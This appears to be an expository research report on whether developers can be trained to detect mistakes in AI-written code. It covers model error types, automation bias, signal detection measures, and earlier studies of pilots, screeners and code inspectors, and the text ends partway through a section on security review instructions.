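# Teaching Developers to Detect Mistakes in AI-Written Code: Evidence on Whether Review Is a Learnable Skill

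## What reviewing AI-written code involves and how skill at it is measured

Code review is the practice of having a second person check a change to a program before it goes into use. For decades another programmer wrote the change, but now a language model often does, increasingly as a coding agent, which plans, edits files and runs code with little step-by-step direction. The amount of code to review has grown as a result. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived, while line-by-line reading often still counts as the main form of human oversight.

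Developers regularly approve model-written code that is wrong, and teachers and employers have tried to train them to stop. Such training can reduce the number of faulty changes that reach users in three ways. Developers may find more of the mistakes, become more suspicious of everything, or get better code from the model by writing clearer requests. Only finding more of the mistakes is skill at detection, and telling it apart from greater suspicion takes some care.

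### The task

The reviewer gets a requirement and a change, reads the change, perhaps runs or tests it, and then accepts, repairs or rejects it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, built a laboratory version of this task for 36 people who knew some Python. Each participant opened a brief listing the requirements, then asked an agent to write one function. The agent's edit went straight into the file. The participant could then read the code, rewrite it, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, and run a set of automatic checks. The change had to pass those checks before hand-off, but participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

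Working developers do much the same with more tools. For *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers. All of them combined several methods, mostly reading and testing, and often used a second model to review the code. Sixteen had at some point given up on a model's solution entirely. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of session time.

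Experimenters need to know which changes are faulty to measure detection, so they usually insert mistakes on purpose, called seeded bugs. Dissanayake and colleagues used two kinds. One made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. The other was a silent defect, a mistake in code that runs and passes the visible tests. A third set of tasks had correct code.

A small example shows why the silent kind is harder. Suppose a shop wants free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more and a charge of 5 euros on the rest, and a model returns this:

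```python
def shipping(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

An order of 30 euros costs 5 euros to ship and an order of 70 ships free, so two sensible tests pass. But an order of exactly 50 euros is wrongly charged for shipping. If the model had written `prices.total()` in the second line, the first run would have stopped with an error message and a line number, because Python lists have no such method. The actual mistake produces no message, so a reviewer has to think to compare the words "or more" with the symbol `>` or to test an order of 50 euros.

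Whether a mistake is silent sometimes depends only on the programming language. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 model-written samples that had failed to compile or had crashed. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for its number type, accounted for 44% of the runtime errors in Rust and about 4 to 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust's debug mode stops the program when an overflow happens, while programs in the other three languages continue running with a wrong number.

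### The mistakes models make

Tufano and colleagues catalogued 87 kinds of problem using code fixes that developers blamed on an AI tool, shared ChatGPT conversations and their own interviews. About a quarter of the cases were errors in building or compiling the code, which tools usually catch without a reviewer. The largest group, 38.8%, was code that did the wrong thing. In that group, about 50 cases left out part of what the developer had asked for, 44 missed an edge case (an unusual but legitimate input), 36 called the wrong library function and 32 called the right one with the wrong parameters. In one conversation, a model extended a program as requested but deleted methods it had added a few messages earlier. In another case, GitHub Copilot updated the version number of an encryption library but made up the checksum, so the script would have rejected the correct download.

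These counts leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, a gap that benchmarks with hidden tests partly fill. For *FeatureArc* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues had ten recent agents build features in stages. They then examined 239 stages in which the agent's own tests covered every acceptance criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial work for another 24.3%. In a sample of 60 such stages, the specification stated the first failing expectation outright in 34 and implied it in 12 more, so a careful reader of the specification could have found most of these mistakes. The agents' own test results were little help, since stages that ended with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages.

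Code can look competent even when it misreads a requirement. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), many agents that had to find the smallest circle enclosing a set of points instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three corners of a triangle. The two circles are identical when no angle of the triangle is above 90 degrees, so a test that uses such a triangle will pass. Mistakes like this often start with an unchecked assumption. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,184 failed agent runs, traces 30.7% of the decisive errors to a false premise on which the later steps built consistently. Agents could ask the user, but in the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents such as Claude Code stopped for a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

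Many mistakes are also omissions. *Harness-IF* (2026) sorted 8,440 failures by coding agents to follow instructions and found that in 77.1% of them the agent fell short of something a rule required. This is mostly because such rules outnumber prohibitions (agents broke the two kinds at similar rates, 23.8% and 20.8%), but a reviewer still can't find missing code just by reading what is there. A change may also break other parts of the program. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, and for nine of the ten the most common cause of failure was that a change broke behaviour the request had not touched.

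Missing input checks and insecure code also belong here. Nogueira and colleagues found that generated code often left out basic input validation, and that out-of-bounds access to a data structure was the most common runtime error in three of their four languages. Most of their models were small or old, so these frequencies are weak evidence about current agents. *SWE-chat* concludes that agent-written code introduces more security vulnerabilities. An insecure default, such as a web service that accepts requests from anyone until somebody changes a setting, tends to be a silent defect because the service still does everything the requirement mentioned.

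*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) cites 34 practitioners and researchers who found that syntax errors were the easiest to deal with and that misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were hard to diagnose.

### Automation bias, over-trust and calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from research on pilots and other operators. It covers two kinds of error, and Diomidis Spinellis (2026) applies both to code in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, for instance by merging a routine that duplicates an existing one. An error of omission is overlooking a problem that the system did not point out, such as a missing error handler.

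Spinellis also suggests why review invites both. A programmer who tries to change unfamiliar code without understanding it usually gets nowhere, and so notices the problem. But a reviewer can approve a change that has already passed its tests while wrongly believing they understand it. Model-written code makes this worse because it tends to look right even when it is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but Spinellis bases it on general psychology and how language models work, and offers no experiment on reviewers.

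Over-trust means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies. It depends on the system as well as the person, so the same quick skim may be over-trust with one agent and a reasonable use of time with a more accurate one. Calibration is the match between a reviewer's confidence and how often they are right. A well-calibrated reviewer who is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts should be wrong on about ten of them. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were far from well calibrated. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect went unresolved, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better calibration is useful, but a reviewer can improve it by expressing doubt more often, without detecting any more defects.

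### Sensitivity and criterion

Measuring a reviewer's skill requires both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty changes the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct changes flagged. The share of correct verdicts is a poor score because if 20 of 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 80% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks of this sort, combines the two. It assumes that every change leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Correct changes produce amounts scattered in a bell curve around a low average, and faulty changes produce a second bell curve around a higher average. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

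d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages and measures how well the reviewer tells faulty code from correct code. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages and measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging code. A positive c means the reviewer flags sparingly.

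Take a reviewer who sees 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, before training and again after one of two imaginary courses. (Twenty is a realistic number. Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed about 5% of requests taken one at a time, and between 16% and 34% when each request built on their own earlier code.)

| | Faulty changes flagged (of 20) | Correct changes flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
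|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After course A | 12 | 18 | 60% | 22.5% | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| After course B | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Before training, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. Both courses raise the hit rate from 40% to 60%, and a study that reported only hits would call them equally good. After course A, however, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(22.5%) is −0.76, which gives a d′ of 1.01. The reviewer tells faulty from correct code no better than before and has simply lowered the threshold. An instruction to flag more might have done as much. After course B, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, a real gain in discrimination. (The fall in c after course B doesn't mean extra suspicion of correct code, since the false-alarm rate is unchanged. The midpoint from which c is measured has moved up.)

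Course A may still be worth paying for. Developers who take it catch four more faults but raise ten more false alarms, which is a good trade wherever a missed fault does more than two and a half times as much harm as a needless investigation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the general point that the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and it treats over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as two ways of setting the threshold wrongly. A shift in criterion can therefore be useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone has learned to detect mistakes.

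Better prompting can reduce the number of faulty changes that reviewers miss without making them better at detecting faults. If a course halves the number of faulty changes from 20 to 10 and the reviewer still flags 40% of them, the number missed falls from 12 to 6.

The distinction between threshold and discrimination also matters with real reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three accepted far fewer of these, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No model's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by more than 15 percentage points. The strict and lenient models therefore differed mainly in threshold, which the hit rates alone would not have shown.

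Some training studies report both sensitivity and criterion. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) does so for images rather than code. Its training session showed 50 AI-generated pictures and only 7 real ones, which might have taught people to answer "AI" more often without making them better at telling the two apart. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12, so most of the improvement seems to be in discrimination.

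A hit rate or false-alarm rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, and to do the same for false alarms and correct items. Small tests are also very noisy. With 20 faulty and 80 correct changes, the standard error of one reviewer's d′ is about 0.34, so a single person's rise from 1.03 to 1.53 after course B could easily be luck, and it takes a group of reviewers to establish the improvement.

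### Four tests of a learnable skill

If detecting mistakes in AI-written code is a skill that people can learn, training should pass four tests.

1. Trained reviewers flag more of the faulty code in examples they have not seen before. Repeating the course examples would measure memory. The new examples also have to match the old ones in difficulty, which is harder than it sounds: in Dissanayake and colleagues' study the share of silent defects resolved ran from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An untrained comparison group helps to separate the course from ordinary practice.

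2. False alarms do not rise to match, so that d′ goes up. A test made up entirely of faulty code can't show this, because a reviewer who flags everything gets full marks.

3. The gain persists for weeks or months, and it persists without help. A checklist or highlighting tool that the reviewer uses during the test is a review aid, and an improvement that vanishes along with the aid was never a skill of the reviewer's.

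4. The gain transfers to kinds of mistakes and tasks that the course did not practise. Someone who has drilled boundary errors like the one in the shipping function should also get better at noticing a dropped requirement. Without transfer, a course would need rewriting each time a new model brought a different mix of mistakes.

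## What research on pilots, operators and screeners says about training against over-trust

Psychologists started trying to train people out of over-trust in the 1990s, first with pilots and later with students who ran simulated control rooms. Their experiments involved no code, but some recorded whether a person who accepted wrong advice had checked it first, which is hard to observe in a code review.

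### Why people stop checking reliable machines

The most influential explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Checking a system that is almost always right rarely finds an error, so operators with several tasks shift their attention to the ones that go wrong without it. Researchers call the resulting lack of checking complacency, and it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from an automated system, occurs partly because their attention is elsewhere and they miss information that contradicts the advice.

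Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe how operators get into the habit of checking automated advice less. Each correct piece of advice raises trust, so the operator puts less effort into checking the next one. Usually nothing bad happens, and the operator concludes that the effort was unnecessary. The more reliable the system, the longer this can go on.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice alone doesn't cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In a later study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, especially the least experienced.

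If the attentional theory is right, a course that teaches developers more about bugs will do little for those who could already find the bug but don't look. How far the theory applies to code review probably depends on how much else the developer is doing. A developer who supervises several coding agents while answering messages is in much the same position as the operator. The theory gives less reason to expect complacency from a developer with one change to read and a free hour.

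### Pilots, crews and warnings

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran the main cockpit studies. In one, 80 students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded far less often than those who relied on the flight instruments alone, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on the same line of research, compares identical events with and without an aid and concludes that the aid itself caused the errors of omission. General carelessness would have shown up in both groups. But the aid also modestly improved performance on all the other events, so removing it would have made performance on those events slightly worse.

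Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots used to computerised cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. The more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. Trying to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves this way.

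The pilots also tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared, if those signs would have fitted their decision. This is a reason to distrust any reviewer's account of how they checked something. A developer who approved a faulty change may sincerely recall checking a boundary case they never looked at.

Two further studies tested whether working in a crew or being trained reduces over-trust. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared students working alone with students working in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the aid did not announce (errors of omission) and to follow directives that the other instruments contradicted (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, 2001) repeated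 the test with professional crews and found that neither the training nor on-screen reminders to verify had any effect.

One possible reason for the difference between the two kinds of error is that wrong advice gives a trained person something to be suspicious of, while nothing prompts them to remember the lesson when an aid stays silent. A requirement that a coding agent silently drops poses the same problem, so this part of the result seems likely to carry over. The finding about crews is also a reason not to assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed, particularly if both have seen the same passing tests. The null result with professional crews is weaker evidence about code, because a crew has to respond to an alarm while flying the aircraft, whereas a reviewer can stop reading the code, write a test and return to it later.

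### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tried something stronger than a warning. Their participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that normally kept oxygen, pressure and other values within range. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could measure what share of the necessary readings each person opened before accepting the diagnosis. Participants also had two smaller tasks to keep them busy.

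Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, used this simulation to compare two kinds of training with 24 participants. Everyone learned that the aid might fail. Half also saw it give false diagnoses during training, while the others practised with an aid that was always right. In the later test, participants who had experienced the failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid gave a false diagnosis in the test, 21% of all participants accepted it, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. That is about five people, far too few to show whether the training had reduced such errors. These participants had generally checked poorly before, so it is plausible that more checking would help.

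A companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), changed the kind of failure. It again started with 24 students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. All of them first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid, and the experimenters warned them all to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults. In the 100-minute test, it missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

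| | Students who only heard the warning | Students who also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The first two rows show a large benefit from experience. The third shows that a little experience was enough, since students who had only heard the warning did nearly as well after a single missed alarm during the test. But experiencing missed alarms didn't help students catch false diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and about three quarters of each group accepted the wrong one.

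Bahner and colleagues report that the earlier training with false diagnoses had the reverse effect. It made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them look at the system more often when no alarm was showing. In both cases, people learned to distrust only the function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues consider this sensible, since one unreliable function does not prove that the others are unreliable, but they still recommend that training include failures of every function.

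The Berlin experiments suggest that a developer who has been misled by passing tests that hid a defect may still believe an agent's explanation of a crash. They do not establish that practice on boundary errors fails to help with other mistakes in the same product, such as missing input checks, because they varied the function of the aid.

The largest of these experiments had 88 students and provides the best evidence on following wrong advice. Reichenbach and colleagues told all of them to cross-check every diagnosis. For half, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the start of the session, then five or 20 correct ones, then another false one at the end. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen the aid fail before, a statistically significant difference.

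Almost all of this protection, however, appeared in the shorter sessions. After five correct diagnoses, six of the 22 students who had not seen the early failure accepted the wrong advice, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, the figures were three and two. There were too few errors to tell whether the protection had faded, but the experiment is poor evidence that it lasts even for the two hours of the longer session. The effect on checking seems to last longer. Over those two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The first group's trust in the aid gradually recovered, but they kept checking.

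The training reliably produced more checking, and more checking sometimes produced fewer errors. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues reported how often participants rejected a correct diagnosis, so d′ can't be calculated. This omission probably matters less in this simulation than it would elsewhere, because the readings unambiguously contradicted a false diagnosis. A suspicious student who opened them and paid attention would reach the right answer whether the diagnosis was correct or false.

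The comparison with code is also weakest here, because the students already knew how to check. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who passed a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding. Verifying most diagnoses took two to four readings. A developer who becomes suspicious of a 600-line change has no equivalent set of readings to consult, and must decide which inputs to try and what the right output would be. Running tests is the nearest equivalent and is better than only reading the code, but silent defects are by definition the ones that the visible tests don't catch. Experiencing failures might therefore make developers check more carefully without improving their ability to choose what to check.

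People can learn from a failure only if they notice it. Bahner and colleagues had students write down each fault during practice and then told them how many they had found, so that nobody would overlook the missed alarms. Developers who use coding agents experience plenty of failures without any training, but they learn nothing from a silent defect when it slips through. By the time a user reports it, the person who approved the change may have moved to another project or forgotten the review.

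### Checking without taking anything in

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues with 56 students, some of whom worked without an aid, 18 students accepted the aid's false diagnosis, even though 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

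In a follow-up, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong advice, six of them without completing the check. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who said that a nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew about the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

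The numbers are tiny, but the finding is important for anyone who wants to train reviewers. A course that rewards visible effort, such as minutes spent or files opened, could teach people to go through the motions. The same goes for a rule that every reviewer must run the tests. What separated the successful students was that they compared the readings with the diagnosis and noticed the mismatch. In code review the corresponding act would be to work out what a function ought to return before looking at what it does return. (Some review tools try to force this by having people decide before they see the model's advice.)

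The effort a check required also mattered. Manzey and colleagues found that students checked simple and moderately complex faults almost completely, but often cut the check short for complex ones, which required them to operate the controls and watch the effect. This was most common among students whose aid carried out the repairs, since they had no other reason to operate the controls. A developer might similarly read an agent's change without running the program, because the agent always does that part. But none of these experiments tested this with code, and a developer usually has more time than someone dealing with a failing oxygen supply.

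### When mistakes are rare

Screeners at airports and hospitals have a different difficulty, because nearly everything they inspect is harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, reproduced this in the laboratory with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers set their own pace, and they gave up sooner on each picture when tools were rare.

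Wolfe and colleagues (2007) used signal detection theory in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* and found that the volunteers' criterion had risen while their sensitivity had stayed about the same.

An imaginary observer with a d′ of 3 shows why this happens. If the threshold is low enough to miss only 7% of targets, the observer also raises a false alarm on about 6% of the empty pictures. With a threshold that misses 30%, false alarms drop below 1%. In a batch of 1,000 pictures with ten targets, the higher threshold would lead the observer to miss about two more targets and avoid about 56 false alarms. That is an improvement if both errors matter equally, but a terrible choice if the targets are bombs, because a miss is then far worse than a false alarm.

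Several attempts to persuade observers to adopt a better threshold for reporting targets failed. Observers did lower their threshold when short bursts of practice interrupted the search. During the practice, targets were common and observers got feedback on every answer. They kept the lower threshold during the following stretch, even though targets were rare again and feedback had stopped. The practice restored their willingness to report targets they could already see, so it counts as a gain in suspicion, though such a gain might well be useful in code reviewers.

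Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake item. This makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real luggage. It also lets supervisors measure hit rates, although screeners may succeed partly because they recognize the pictures. The equivalent for code would be to add bugs deliberately to the changes a developer reviews, much as some programming teachers do in class, and to remove them before anything is merged.

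Unlike these observers, reviewers can run a doubtful function and can change their mind before the code goes into use. The second protection may matter a good deal. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the prevalence effect largely disappeared when people could take back an answer they had just given, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, found that this option was not enough with harder images. Silent defects seem closer to the harder images, since a reviewer who has overlooked one usually doesn't sense a mistake. Unlimited time doesn't solve the problem either, because the volunteers in the original experiment had no time limit and still stopped early.

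Mistakes in AI-written code are also much more common than weapons in luggage. At the failure rates Cuadron and Gupta measured, the laboratory results would imply a modest prevalence effect, if they apply to reading code at all. But automatic tests remove many obviously broken changes before a person sees them, so reviewers will encounter fewer defects as the tests and agents improve.

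## Earlier experiments on training people to inspect human-written code

Unlike the students in the Berlin experiments, who already knew how to check a diagnosis, code reviewers often don't know how to check a change. Software engineers were trying to teach each other this long before language models wrote code. In what they called inspection, several people read a program or a requirements document, note its faults, and usually meet to pool what they found. Most experiments on inspection compared ways of reading, and few had an untrained group, so they are better evidence about which methods find more faults than about whether training works.

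### How much inspectors differ

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) gave 32 professional programmers at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation a four-hour tutorial on three techniques. Each programmer then used each technique once, on a different program. Another 42 people did the same as part of a university course. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total, most of them made by the original programmers. In one fault, which resembled the mistake in the shipping function, a program that should have indexed only words of more than three letters also indexed words of exactly three.

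Professionals found an average of 49.8% of a program's faults in a single session, with results ranging from none to all. Some of this spread came from differences between the programs and techniques rather than between the people. Across all 74 participants, years of professional work explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of faults found (a correlation of 0.22). The professionals believed they had found 75.1% of the faults on average, so reviewers' overconfidence predates AI-written code.

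The three techniques differed in what people did with the program:

- Functional testers chose inputs on the basis of the specification, ran the program and compared its output with what the specification required.
- Structural testers wrote tests that would run every statement in the program, and saw the specification only afterwards.
- Code readers ran nothing. They used stepwise abstraction, which means working out what each small piece of code does, combining these into a description of the whole program, and comparing that description with the specification.

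In the shipping function, a code reader would note that one line adds up the prices and that the rest returns 0 for totals above 50 and 5 otherwise. Together, these lines charge 5 euros for shipping on orders up to and including 50 euros, but under the requirement an order of exactly 50 euros ships free.

The professionals found 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They had mostly used functional testing in their own work and believed it was the most effective. Among the students, reading did about as well as functional testing. An earlier study by Hetzel had found reading inferior, but its participants read in a different way. Code readers also had the best sense of how well they had done. Their estimates correlated at 0.79 with the share of faults they found, while the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to the share they found.

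Testers reported only 70% of the faults that their own test output revealed, much like the students in Berlin who opened the right readings but absorbed nothing from them. The tests covered 97% of the statements on average, and coverage did not correlate with the number of faults found.

These results suggest that the method matters and that a few hours are enough to teach a useful one. They don't show how much anyone improved, because everyone was trained and Basili and Selby compared the techniques only afterward. Basili and Selby also didn't report false alarms, and every program was faulty, so d′ can't be calculated.

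### Checklists, scenarios and perspectives

Inspectors in industry usually read either without a method, which researchers call ad hoc reading, or with a checklist. A checklist is a set of questions drawn from past faults, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", that the reviewer answers while going through the document. The questions point to places where faults are common, but usually don't explain how to answer them.

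Scenario-based reading replaces the question with a procedure and gives each team member a different kind of fault to look for. A scenario for boundary mistakes might tell the reviewer to list every threshold in the requirement, write down what should happen just below, at and just above it, and then find the comparison in the code that decides each case. A reviewer following these steps on the shipping function would have to consider an order of exactly 50 euros.

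Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested the three approaches with 48 graduate students in teams of three. After two 75-minute lectures and a practice inspection, the teams inspected two requirements documents, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The members of the scenario teams looked for inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions respectively. Porter and Votta, in a follow-up also titled *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers. The average team found the following shares of the known faults:

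| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios performed best every time, even though they covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. The checklist was no better than reading without one. The professionals did worse than the students, possibly because the students were taking a course in formal methods and most of each document was in a formal notation. Each figure for the professionals is an average of two inspections, so the consistent ordering is more informative than any single number. The meetings produced no net gain, because teams found about as many new faults there as they failed to record from their members' earlier reading.

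Attempts to repeat the result elsewhere were less successful. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, got partly different results using the original investigators' materials, which they had difficulty applying in a setting with different cultures and skills. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, tested whether the step-by-step procedure helped. They gave 43 graduate students either scenarios or short checklists with the same focus, and found no evidence that the procedure improved detection. The students accepted the checklists more readily. If that result is right, much of the benefit of scenarios may come from giving each reviewer a narrow job, which a team leader can do without training anyone.

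In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of a different person who will use the document, such as a tester, a developer or a user, and does some of that person's work. The tester might write test cases from the requirements and report a fault wherever the right result is unclear. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists experiments and replications, with students and professionals, that mostly favour this method over checklists and other techniques.

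Replications by Regnell and colleagues in 2000 found no significant difference between reviewing perspectives, according to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted development. This casts doubt on the usual explanation for the method, that reviewers with different perspectives find different faults and so cover more as a team. The method may still work, perhaps because a concrete task makes people read more carefully. That would be a reason to give every reviewer such a task, with less need to match roles to kinds of fault.

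Most of this evidence concerns requirements documents. Experiments on code are fewer and don't agree about checklists. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no difference between checklist and ad hoc readers in faults detected, effort or false positives. But in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* (2003), a checklist written specifically for object-oriented code was the most effective of three techniques overall. A version of stepwise abstraction, in which inspectors reconstructed the specification from the code, seemed to work better when the code needed to understand one part was scattered across the program. Large changes by coding agents are often scattered in this way too, so the best technique may depend on the change.

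It is also hard to treat these results as evidence of a learnable skill, because scenarios and checklists are review aids and the participants had them in hand during the test. Porter and Votta deliberately never moved a team from scenarios back to ad hoc or checklist reading, because using scenarios might have influenced how its members read afterwards. This was sensible for comparing methods, but that influence would have been the most interesting thing to measure in a study of training.

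### Teaching people to understand programs

Porter and Siy concluded from statistical models of inspections that better techniques for detecting faults would make inspections more effective than organising them better would. This agrees with the poor results for meetings, but leaves open what a course should teach if procedure matters so little.

In 1994, Stan Rifkin and Lionel Deimel first proposed teaching inspectors program comprehension, or how to understand code, instead of giving them more rules for running an inspection. An inspector who can't work out what a function does is unlikely to notice that it does the wrong thing, however well the meeting is organised.

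*Program Comprehension Techniques Improve Software Inspections* (Rifkin and Deimel, 2000) is a case study, which is a weak design for testing the effect of training. A case study can show that results improved after a course, but without a comparable group that didn't take it, the improvement might be due to easier code, new management or the extra attention that inspections received. It also can't separate the effect of better comprehension from that of more careful reading. Despite its confident title, the study doesn't prove that the training works, though it does give a reason to run an experiment.

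The better support for their idea is indirect and comes from Basili and Selby's controlled comparison, in which stepwise abstraction, a comprehension technique, did well. This shows that people who read for understanding find many faults, but it doesn't show whether a course can turn a poor reader of code into a good one.

### Being told to look

Some reviewers miss a fault they could recognise because they are thinking about something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters, separately from the effect of a checklist. Their 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a 160-line Java change online. All were asked to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests.

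The change contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm with well-known weaknesses. One group received no instructions about security. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability was. One of these three groups also got a general checklist of 22 questions, and another got a checklist of seven questions chosen for this change. Both checklists had a question relevant to each flaw.

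| | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instructions | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instructions and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

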